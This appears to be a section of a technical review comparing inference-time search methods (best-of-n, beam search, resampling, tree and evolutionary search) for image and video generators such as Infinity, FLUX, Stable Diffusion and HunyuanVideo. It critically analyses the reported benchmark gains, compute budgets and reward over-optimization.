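Suppose a language model has written the first three lines of a solution to an equation. A search program can process these lines once and reuse that work for many endings, or abandon them early. A verifier can also check them for mistakes. The lines are final, so a sign error in the second line will still be there at the end.

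With a diffusion model, a program can also abandon an unfinished image, or reuse it by copying the partly denoised latent and finishing each copy separately. A stochastic sampler turns the copies into different images, but a deterministic one turns them all into the same image unless the program adds noise.

An unfinished image is harder to check because a half-denoised latent is still full of noise, so programs usually score an estimate of the clean image instead. This gives images one advantage over text, since the estimate covers the whole picture, while three lines of algebra don't show the fourth. Singhal and colleagues point out that resampling is difficult with ordinary language models because the program has to predict the reward of a complete text from its beginning. Snell and colleagues trained a step-level verifier to judge partial solutions, but searching harder still lowered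 accuracy on easy questions.

### Beam search with Infinity

Riise and colleagues ran their main experiment on the 200 DrawBench prompts with a 2-billion-parameter version of Infinity, which generates each image in 13 stages. They compared random search (best-of-n) with two guided methods. Greedy search tries several versions of each stage's tokens, completes an image from each, and keeps the version whose image scores best. Beam search does the same but keeps the best two or three partial images.

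Keeping three partial images and trying five versions of each gives 195 images in total, and trying ten versions gives 390. The table also includes Ma and colleagues' results for FLUX, which has 12 billion parameters.

| Model and method | Images | Evaluations | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity-2B, no search | 1 | 13 | 0.94 |
| Infinity-8B, no search | 1 | 13 | 1.14 |
| Infinity-2B, random search | 195 | 2,535 | 1.48 |
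| Infinity-2B, random search | 390 | 5,070 | 1.52 |
| Infinity-2B, greedy search | 390 | 2,730 | 1.62 |
| Infinity-2B, beam search | 195 | 1,365 | 1.59 |
| Infinity-2B, beam search | 390 | 2,730 | 1.68 |
| FLUX, no search | 1 | 30 | 0.97 |
| FLUX, random search | 96 | 2,880 | 1.58 |

Beam search with 195 images beat random search with 390, using about a quarter of the evaluations. With beam search, the small Infinity model matched FLUX's score after search, and the larger beam search raised Infinity's score further. ImageReward both guided and scored all these searches, but beam search also raised the overall GenEval score from 0.67 to 0.83 and the counting score from 0.60 to 0.85. For an example prompt asking for six keys, Infinity drew the right number only with the search.

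Riise and colleagues attribute the advantage over FLUX to Infinity's discrete tokens.

### Are tokens the reason?

Most of Infinity's improvement came from plain selection. Random search with 390 images raised its ImageReward score by 0.58. Beam search added another 0.16, the only part of the gain that could come from searching over tokens. FLUX, a diffusion model, gained 0.61 from random search with only 96 images, so it was at no disadvantage when both models just generated more images.

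Ma and colleagues tried a branching search on FLUX, and it scored lower than random search. But their method chose between estimates of the clean image, while Riise and colleagues completed every candidate before scoring it. The two searches therefore differed in what the verifier scored as well as in whether the model used tokens.

The extra gain from beam search was also smaller on T2I-CompBench++. With 195 images per prompt and ImageReward as the verifier, beam search tied with random search on color. It led by 0.03 on spatial relations and by 0.01 in the other four categories. For shape, random search raised the score from 0.47 to 0.62, and beam search raised it to 0.63.

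Riise and colleagues report that Infinity gained about twice as much as FLUX on this benchmark. But they used 195 images for Infinity and 64 for FLUX, with different verifiers. They also report a gain of 0.08 on shape for FLUX, while Ma and colleagues got 0.11 when they selected with ImageReward alone.

Counting evaluations can overstate how much computation beam search saves. Riise and colleagues caution that evaluations of different architectures don't take comparable amounts of computation. The amount also varies between stages within Infinity. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *TTS-VAR*, measured memory use and computation at each of the 13 stages, and found that the early ones use very little and the late ones a lot. Beam search saves runs of the early stages, but every completed image still needs the last one. If each stage took 1.5 times as much computation as the one before, beam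 search with 195 images would save about 15% of the computation, rather than the 46% suggested by counting evaluations.

Beam search produced better images than random search on DrawBench when both completed the same number of images, so the guidance helped. But the algorithm doesn't depend on the tokens being discrete. Each of Infinity's tokens can take 2³² (about four billion) values, so the program can't list the possible next stages and draws a few at random, as it would with latents. Beam search needs a saved partial image, a random way to continue it, and a score for the result. A diffusion model with a stochastic sampler can supply all three.

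### Resampling during denoising

Feynman-Kac steering, the resampling method of Singhal and colleagues, makes use of shared beginnings in diffusion. In their main image experiment it worked as follows:

1. The program starts four latents from random noise and denoises them with a stochastic sampler of 100 steps.
2. After every 20 steps, it computes the clean-image estimate of each latent, decodes it, and scores it with ImageReward.
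3. It gives each latent a weight of exp(10 × s), where s is the highest score on that latent's path so far.
4. It draws four latents from the current four, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. It may copy a strong latent several times and drop a weak one.
5. It continues denoising, and fresh noise makes the copies diverge.
6. At the end, a final weight corrects for the earlier ones so that they multiply to the weight in the target distribution. The user receives the highest-scoring image.

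The factor of 10 makes the selection strongly favor high scores. If the four scores are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, each draw picks the top latent 86% of the time and the bottom one 0.6% of the time. A latent that would have become the best image is therefore unlikely to be kept after one poor early score.

The next table compares this method with best-of-4.

| Base model | GenEval, one image | GenEval, best-of-4 | GenEval, resampling | ImageReward, best-of-4 | ImageReward, resampling |
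|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4 | 0.441 | 0.546 | 0.549 | 0.800 | 0.927 |
| SD 1.5 | 0.448 | 0.524 | 0.546 | 0.737 | 0.898 |
| SD 2.1 | 0.510 | 0.617 | 0.629 | 0.888 | 1.006 |
| SDXL | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.649 | 1.236 | 1.298 |

Resampling won every comparison in the table. On GenEval, which did not guide the search, it raised the best-of-4 score by 0.003 to 0.022, while best-of-4 had raised the single-image score by 0.076 to 0.107. As with Infinity, plain selection accounted for most of the improvement.

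Whether resampling beats best-of-n can depend on the sampler. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) compares the two methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a stochastic and a deterministic sampler. With the stochastic sampler, resampling four latents gave an ImageReward score of 0.826, compared with 0.742 for best-of-4. With the deterministic sampler, resampling scored 0.636 and best-of-4 scored 0.682. The pattern was the same on SDXL. This is probably because copies of a latent stay identical under a deterministic sampler and take places that different images could have filled.

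Resampling helped far more when the desired output was rare, as in Singhal and colleagues' toxic-language test with two text diffusion models. SSD-LM denoises continuous numbers that represent words, while MDLM works with discrete tokens. The table shows the share of texts that a separate classifier flagged as toxic.

| Model | One sample | Best-of-8 | Resampling, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD-LM (continuous) | 1.2% | 8.1% | 29.7% |
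| MDLM (discrete) | 1.9% | 10.8% | 48.3% |

Resampling can exceed the eightfold limit of best-of-8 because it favors promising texts in each of 50 rounds. The discrete model ended with a higher rate of toxic texts than the continuous model, but the researchers also scored its unfinished texts differently, by sampling several possible completions. The continuous model still produced more than three times as many toxic texts with resampling as with best-of-8, so search can work well with continuous states.

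### Why early scores mislead

Because the clean-image estimate is an average of the images that could follow, it may not look like any of them. Suppose an early latent is certain to produce six keys, with five in fixed positions and the sixth on either the left or the right. The estimate shows five clear keys and two faint ones. A counter might report five or seven, although every finished image would have six.

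Even the true average reward would not be the right guide. Imagine that one latent always leads to a score of 0.5, while another leads to 1 in 30% of cases and to 0 otherwise. The second latent has the lower average, 0.3. But a program that finishes four copies of it and keeps the best will get a 1 about 76% of the time. A search should therefore value a latent by its chance of an excellent result. The value that belongs to the RLHF target is

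V = β × ln(average of exp(r/β))

where the average is over all the images the base model could produce from that latent. With β = 0.1, the first latent has a value of 0.5 and the second about 0.88.

*Diffusion Tree Sampling* (Jain, Sareen and colleagues, 2025) reports the errors on simple two-dimensional data, where the true values could be estimated by finishing each noisy point 1,000 times. At high noise levels, the clean estimates were essentially random guesses, and the values computed from them were biased and varied widely. Finishing each point once also gave a poor estimate.

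For real image generators, Singhal and colleagues found that the correlation between early and final ImageReward scores rises as denoising proceeds. Kim and colleagues treat early scores as reliable enough to act on once the correlation reaches about 0.6, so they started to intervene at step 40 of 100 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, step 24 of 100 for SDXL and step 12 of 28 for FLUX.

A rough calculation shows how little a correlation of 0.6 helps. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a program has enough computing for four complete images. Best-of-4 would return an image 1.03 standard deviations above average. The program could instead denoise seven latents 40% of the way and finish only the two with the best early scores. This would take the same amount of computing, since 7 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.6 = 4.

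| Correlation between early and final scores | Expected score of the better finished image |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 |

Early pruning does worse than best-of-4 at a correlation of 0.3 and only slightly better at 0.6. The calculation also leaves out the time spent on scoring. When Kim and colleagues timed a batch of 16 latents on Stable Diffusion 1.5, decoding and scoring the estimates took almost four times as long as a denoising step. A resampling program can recover some of this loss by copying a promising latent several times, but it still depends on the same scores.

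Image models that use tokens have this problem too. Chen and colleagues scored the images that Infinity's early stages produce and found that the scores predicted the quality of the finished pictures poorly. On GenEval, Infinity scored 0.695 without search. Selecting among eight samples by the raw reward of the current image raised this to 0.718, but best-of-8 reached 0.736. Chen and colleagues suggest that early mistakes may do more harm in Infinity than in diffusion models, because Infinity's tokens stay fixed while a diffusion sampler can still revise the whole latent.

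The proposed method starts with eight times as many candidates as it will finish. In the early stages, it groups them by visual structure and keeps one from each group to preserve different layouts. It selects by reward only later, when the scores are more reliable. Starting with 64 candidates and finishing eight gave a GenEval score of 0.753. Even starting with 16 and finishing two gave 0.740, slightly better than best-of-8.

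### Tree search and noise search

Another way to avoid misleading early scores is to finish every candidate, as Riise and colleagues did. Jain and colleagues do this for diffusion with a method based on Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs. Each point in the tree is a latent, and each branch is one random denoising step. The program repeats the following cycle:

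1. It follows the tree from the start, choosing branches with high estimated values.
2. It adds a new branch by denoising one step with fresh noise.
3. It finishes the image from there and scores it.
4. It uses the score to update the value of every latent along the path.

A latent has infinitely many possible next steps, so the program has to limit how many it tries. It allows more branches from latents it has visited more often. As the tree grows, the program bases each early latent's value on many finished images instead of one blurry estimate.

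On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DrawBench prompts, tree search matched best-of-n's ImageReward score with as little as a fifth of the compute. When the reward was an aesthetic score, Feynman-Kac steering scored higher than tree search, but its images were obviously over-optimized, while those from tree search still matched their prompts. Tree search is harder to run in parallel than best-of-n because each cycle depends on earlier ones.

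Ramesh and Mardani's *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search* (2025) takes the opposite approach, relying on clean-image estimates throughout. At every denoising step, their program tries four candidates for the fresh noise, keeps the one with the best-scoring estimate, and repeats this 20 times. On average, 40% of the candidates in each round are entirely new, and the rest are small changes to the current best.

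The noise search used 1,440 evaluations per image, while the best-of-n baseline drew only four images, using 72 evaluations. The last row below is my estimate for best-of-80, which would match the noise search's budget. I assumed that scores follow bell curves and inferred their spread from the gain of best-of-4.

| Method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Evaluations | Brightness | Compressibility | CLIP |
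|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 18 | 0.480 | 0.631 | 0.246 |
| Best-of-4 | 72 | 0.516 | 0.685 | 0.267 |
| Beam search on clean-image estimates | 144 | 0.498 | 0.701 | 0.268 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 3,888 | 0.608 | 0.732 | 0.289 |
| Noise search | 1,440 | 0.711 | 0.805 | 0.297 |
| Best-of-80 (estimated) | 1,440 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.297 |

The noise search does much better than best-of-80 on brightness and file size but only matches it on CLIP, which measures how well an image fits its prompt. We would expect this if early scores were the problem, because a blurry estimate already shows how bright an image will be but may not show how many keys it will contain. The estimate is rough, though, and the noise search has another advantage. It isn't limited to typical images from the base model, because its repeated small changes can lead to noise that the ordinary sampler would almost never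 draw.

The beam search has no such advantage. It used twice the evaluations of best-of-4 and was practically level with it on CLIP.

### Best-of-N Guidance

Resampling also reduces variety, because copies of one latent tend to produce similar images. Kim and colleagues try to avoid this by moving latents instead of copying them. At a few denoising steps, they find the latent whose clean-image estimate scores highest, then shift each of the others slightly so that its own estimate moves toward the highest-scoring one. This requires no reward gradients and no extra runs of the generator.

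They compared the method with plain best-of-n and resampling on two generators, with two samplers each and with two, three or four images. Three measures for each combination made 36 comparisons, and Best-of-N Guidance came first or tied for first in 29. The wins were unevenly distributed:

| Measure | First or tied, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| ImageReward, which guided the search | 11 |
| CLIP | 12 |
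| GenEval | 6 |

On GenEval, the strictest test of whether an image follows its prompt, the method came first in only six of twelve comparisons. Five of those wins were on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where four images with the stochastic sampler scored 0.555, compared with 0.525 for best-of-4. On SDXL, the method won one of six comparisons.

The advantage also depended on the reward. When HPSv2 guided the search instead of ImageReward, the best of four guided images scored 0.288 on HPSv2, compared with 0.287 for the best of four ordinary images. With the newer HPSv3, resampling did better than guidance. Best-of-N Guidance adds only about 14% to the time for four images, but these results don't show that it reliably improves on selection.

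A smaller experiment tested when to intervene. The researchers applied the guidance at different points in a 100-step run on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Guided steps | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (best-of-4) | 0.713 | 0.532 |
| 20–24 | 0.753 | 0.523 |
| 40–44 | 0.875 | 0.559 |
| 60–64 | 0.849 | 0.526 |
| 80–84 | 0.866 | 0.528 |

Kim and colleagues explain that early scores are too inaccurate to help, and that by the later steps the layout has settled. Late guidance can still make an image more attractive, but it can't easily add a missing key. If they are right, there is only a short period when scores are accurate enough to guide a search and the composition can still change. The GenEval differences come from a single run on 553 prompts and are small enough that chance could explain part of them. The ImageReward results give clearer evidence that step 20 is too early.

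### Which obstacle is real?

The evidence suggests that search can work with continuous latents. Tree search beat best-of-n on a continuous image model when it judged latents by finished images, and resampling greatly outperformed best-of-n on a continuous text model. Early scores were still misleading in Infinity, even though it uses discrete tokens.

The lack of prefixes is an obstacle with deterministic samplers, but developers can often remove this obstacle by switching to a stochastic sampler. The switch may worsen results, since the base model in tests by Domingo-Enrich and colleagues scored lower with added noise.

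Unreliable early scores are the main obstacle. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a similar diagnosis in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, writing that "most partial trajectories provide little information" about the final reward. They also explain that if a program knew the average of exp(r/β) over the images that could follow from each latent, it could steer every sample directly to the RLHF target without discarding any; the mathematics is the same for tokens.

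Better early scores improve results. Singhal and colleagues used a classifier that other researchers had trained on noisy images, so it could judge an unfinished image without first estimating the clean one. When they used it to steer an image model toward chosen ImageNet categories with four samples, the average probability of the right category rose from 0.59 to 0.88. Better resampling explains only part of that gain, because the classifier also supplied gradients that guided the denoising. Wang and colleagues instead learn how promising each state is from earlier runs of the sampler. They report better results than other inference-time methods with the same budget, for both images and text.

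Learning to predict the final reward takes extra training, which a developer may have to repeat for each new reward. This loses part of the convenience of best-of-n, which works with any scorer immediately. For a developer who always uses the same reward, fine-tuning the generator may be simpler, since it needs no search afterward.

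## Video generation: costlier samples and a sequence in time

Many video generators are diffusion models that denoise all the frames of a clip together. Best-of-n and reward fine-tuning work on them much as they do on image models, but each sample takes far more computation, which makes it hard to use a large n. Other video models generate frames, or chunks of several frames, in order. A program can then judge the first few seconds before generating the rest, as it can with the first lines of a written answer, so guided search regains some of the advantage it has with text.

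### What a sample costs

*Video-T1* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a video's function evaluations as the number of denoising steps times the number of frames in its latent. A clip with 20 latent frames and 50 steps then takes 1,000 evaluations, while an image with 50 steps takes 50. Other papers count a pass over the whole clip as one evaluation, so budgets from different papers aren't comparable.

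Needing more compute per sample doesn't by itself favor training over selection, because reinforcement learning also has to generate videos. Best-of-16 generates 15 more videos per request than a tuned model does. If training requires a million sampled videos, and we leave out the compute for updating the weights, training takes less total compute than best-of-16 after about 67,000 requests, however long each video takes to generate. Latency is a bigger problem for selection. If a clip takes five minutes on one GPU, best-of-16 takes 80 minutes on the same GPU.

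Reward gradients need especially large amounts of memory for video, because backpropagation has to pass through the decoder for many frames. In *Inference-Time Text-to-Video Alignment with Diffusion Latent Beam Search*, Oshima, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) measured memory use on Latte, a video generator with 1.1 billion parameters. Ordinary sampling took 16.3 gigabytes and their gradient-free search took 38.9, while the gradient-based method DAS needed more than 48. Reward gradients can still be used with video models, as Prabhudesai and colleagues did in a method published in 2024.

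### What video rewards measure

A video can fail in ways a picture can't. For example, a dog may turn into a different dog, or a horse that should gallop may stand still. Oshima and colleagues used six automatic measures from the VBench benchmark. The last column follows from how each measure works.

| Measure | How it works | Effect of a frozen clip |
|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | Compares each frame with the first and the previous one | Perfect score |
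| Motion smoothness | Removes every other frame, rebuilds it from its neighbors and checks the match | Near-perfect score |
| Dynamic degree | Adds up the estimated movement between frames | Lowest score |
| Aesthetic quality | Rates the look of each frame | No penalty |
| Imaging quality | Checks each frame for blur, noise and bad exposure | No penalty |
| Text-video consistency | Compares eight frames with the prompt | Penalty only if the prompt needs movement |

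This makes over-optimization easy. When Oshima and colleagues picked the best of 64 videos by consistency, smoothness or frame quality alone, the chosen videos tended to have little motion. Picking by dynamic degree often favored videos with inconsistent subjects.

To address this, they combined the measures in a weighted sum, with weights chosen to best match the scores that Gemini 1.5, a vision-language model, gave to sample videos. Prompts with a lot of action needed more weight on movement than prompts such as "cat looks at the camera", so no single set of weights suited every prompt. Gemini's scores also matched human ratings imperfectly, with a correlation of only 0.49 on one dataset. It gave 8 out of 10 to a video for a prompt about a picnic with six sandwiches and two bottles of juice, but people had rated that video 1.5 out of 5.

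Developers can also train a reward model on human preferences between videos. The most common one in these studies is called either VideoReward or VideoAlign. It gives separate scores for visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt. The scores have no meaningful zero, so percentage gains can be absurdly large. *Stream-T1* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists an 11,400% improvement in motion quality because the score rose from −0.002 to 0.226.

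### Searching over whole videos

*Video-T1* tested best-of-n with up to 30 videos on six generators. It used three models that judge videos as verifiers, separately and together. The researchers also tried a tree search on the three generators that produce frames in order. The table gives the better VBench result from best-of-n or tree search, along with the score for one VBench category, which tests whether several requested objects appear.

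| Generator | VBench total, before | After search | Multiple objects, before | After search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-5B | 81.6 | 84.4 | 62.1 | 84.5 |
| CogVideoX-2B | 80.9 | 83.9 | 62.6 | 63.8 |
| OpenSora 1.2 | 79.8 | 81.7 | 63.3 | 67.0 |
| Pyramid-Flow (SD3) | 81.7 | 85.3 | 50.7 | 78.0 |
| Pyramid-Flow (FLUX) | 81.6 | 86.5 | 61.1 | 88.9 |
| NOVA | 78.6 | 79.8 | 67.9 | 69.9 |

Every generator improved, and the gains leveled off as the number of samples grew, as they do for text and images. Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more from search, but the totals support this only loosely, since CogVideoX-2B gained slightly more than CogVideoX-5B. Motion smoothness and flicker improved little. Liu and colleagues suggest that flicker is hard for verifiers to judge and that current generators can't reliably produce smooth motion.

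Oshima and colleagues searched during denoising instead. At every step, their beam search extends each latent with several samples of fresh noise and scores estimates of the finished videos. A more accurate version, called lookahead, replaces the usual one-step estimate with six quick denoising steps. The scores below are the same weighted sum that guided the search.

| Method | CogVideoX-5B, 6-second clips | Evaluations | Wan 2.1-1.3B, 5-second clips | Evaluations |
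|---|---|---|---|---|
| One video | 0.429 | 50 | 0.313 | 50 |
| Best-of-128 | 0.478 | 6,400 | 0.357 | 6,400 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates per step | 0.481 | 1,200 | 0.357 | 1,200 |
| Beam search with lookahead, 16 candidates per step | 0.517 | 4,900 | 0.393 | 5,000 |

Beam search matched best-of-128 with about a fifth of the evaluations. If scores follow a bell curve, best-of-n would need a few hundred thousand videos per prompt to reach a score of 0.517 on CogVideoX. Counting evaluations makes beam search look more efficient than it is, because it has to decode and score videos at every step, but it also did better when the researchers compared running times. Three human raters also preferred its videos to those from best-of-64, so the gain was not just an artifact of the reward.

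Guided search did better here than in Ma and colleagues' experiments on FLUX, where branching did worse than random search. Better estimates are one likely reason, since even two or three lookahead steps clearly helped. Frequent selection may be another, given that Feynman-Kac steering, which resamples only occasionally, did not beat best-of-n in the same video experiments.

*Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search* (2025) presents EvoSearch, which finishes every video before scoring it instead of relying on early estimates. It then makes small random changes to the starting noises or half-denoised latents of the winning videos and generates new videos from the altered versions. VideoReward guided the search, and the table shows results on other measures. Movement and physics are two of the six categories in the average.

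| Method | Movement | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 1.3B, one video | 13.2 | 64.4 | 46.6 |
| Best-of-n | 15.4 | 56.1 | 47.0 |
| EvoSearch | 16.5 | 57.5 | 48.7 |
| HunyuanVideo 13B, one video | 8.8 | 56.1 | 47.6 |
| Best-of-n | 6.6 | 47.6 | 45.9 |
| EvoSearch | 7.7 | 61.5 | 49.5 |

On HunyuanVideo, best-of-n lowered the average, which suggests that even mild selection can do harm when the reward misses something important. But the physics scores look like fractions of about 40 videos (56.10% is 23 of 41, and 47.62% is 20 of 42), so chance could explain these drops.

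The same paper compared the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan using EvoSearch with the 14-billion version generating a single video in the same running time. The smaller model scored −0.15 on VideoReward, and the larger one scored −1.24. This resembles the language result for small models, but VideoReward had also guided the search, and the larger model ran without search.

### Generating a video in order

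Tree-of-Frames, the tree search in *Video-T1*, starts from up to seven first frames and checks them for objects, colors and layout. It then extends the promising ones, checks their motion, drops the weaker branches, and finally judges the whole video. On the three generators that produce video in order, it scored about the same as best-of-n with 31% to 35% of the computation.

A video model can build on a prefix without using tokens. Pyramid-Flow denoises continuous latents one stretch of video at a time, and each finished stretch serves as a prefix for the next.

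Selecting a good prefix before generating the rest of a video can help a lot. Suppose a video has ten chunks, and each has an independent 80% chance of being free of defects. Only 11% of videos are clean throughout, and best-of-4 with a perfect verifier finds a clean one 37% of the time. If the program instead makes four attempts at each chunk and keeps a clean one before moving on, it succeeds 98% of the time. Both methods generate 40 chunks. Best-of-n would need 37 complete videos to do as well.

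Selecting chunk by chunk also moves the output much further from the base model. With a continuous reward, each choice among four adds 0.64 nats of KL divergence, so ten choices add 6.4, about as much as best-of-1,600 over whole videos. Ten rounds of best-of-4 can make a type of video about a million times as common, compared with at most four times for a single round. This can produce rare good videos, but also rare ones that exploit the reward.

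Tu and colleagues tested chunk-by-chunk beam search on LongLive, a diffusion model that generates long videos with a few denoising steps per chunk. Because each chunk is finished before the next begins, the reward models score clean frames rather than the blurry estimates that hamper search during denoising. One score covers the new chunk's frames individually, and another covers the last ten chunks as a video.

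The full method, Stream-T1, also starts each chunk from noise similar to the noise that produced the previous good chunk, and it uses the scores to decide which earlier chunks the model keeps in memory. The table gives results for 30-second videos, and its first three columns are VideoAlign scores.

| Method | Motion quality | Visual quality | Match to prompt | Imaging quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
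| LongLive | −0.002 | −0.169 | 1.073 | 68.99 |
| Best-of-n | 0.062 | −0.083 | 1.160 | 69.34 |
| Beam search | 0.165 | −0.077 | 1.159 | 69.05 |
| Stream-T1 | 0.226 | −0.073 | 1.170 | 69.10 |

Beam search clearly beat best-of-n only on motion, where a local fault in a long video should matter most. Best-of-n had the best imaging quality. The comparison doesn't report compute budgets. Tu and colleagues list VideoAlign among the rewards that can guide their search, so the motion gain may be partly over-optimization. Reward-based selection seems to matter more than the two extra features, since without it Stream-T1's motion score fell to 0.014, close to LongLive's.

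The frozen-video problem took another form here. When the score for separate frames had too much weight, the search produced repeated or stagnant frames, since copying an attractive frame reliably earns another high score. Tu and colleagues capped that weight. A clean chunk can also be hard to continue well, just as a correct line of algebra can fail to bring a solution closer, and a score for the video so far doesn't measure this.

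### Reward fine-tuning of video models

In *DanceGRPO*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained HunyuanVideo with a reinforcement learning method similar to Flow-GRPO, using 64 GPUs and more than 10,000 prompts. The rewards were VideoAlign's scores for visual quality, which rose from 4.51 to 7.03, and motion quality, which rose from 1.37 to 3.85. Human artists also preferred the trained model's videos in a test with 200 prompts.

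Xue and colleagues dropped VideoAlign's prompt-matching score from training because it was unstable. They also found that training led to reward hacking if the videos in a group started from different noise, so they gave every video for the same prompt the same starting noise. The model then learns only from differences that arise later in denoising, whereas best-of-n with a deterministic sampler can choose only among starting noises. The two methods may therefore improve different things, which would be a reason to combine them.

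*Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) trained the newer HunyuanVideo 1.5 on all three VideoAlign scores. In one of its two reward settings, the total score rose from 0.07 to 0.28 with DanceGRPO and to 0.49 with the paper's method, SAGE-GRPO, both without a KL penalty. In the other setting, both methods scored below the original model, at −0.22 and −0.12. Training on a learned video reward evidently doesn't guarantee a higher score even on that reward.

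None of these studies compares best-of-n with reward fine-tuning on one video model with one reward. Oshima and colleagues come close with the generator VideoCrafter2. On prompts with a lot of action, the base model scored 0.337, a version trained with DPO scored 0.335, and the DPO version with beam search scored 0.359. This comparison omits beam search on the base model, which they tested separately, and the DPO version was not trained on the reward used to score the videos.

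The EvoSearch and DanceGRPO experiments share a base model, HunyuanVideo, and a reward model. But they used different prompts and score scales, and DanceGRPO left out one of the reward model's three scores. A direct test would apply best-of-n to the original HunyuanVideo, using the same prompts and two scores as DanceGRPO, and find the n at which it matches the trained model. The test would also have to measure movement and the match to the prompt separately, because either method could raise both scores by favoring attractive videos in which little happens.
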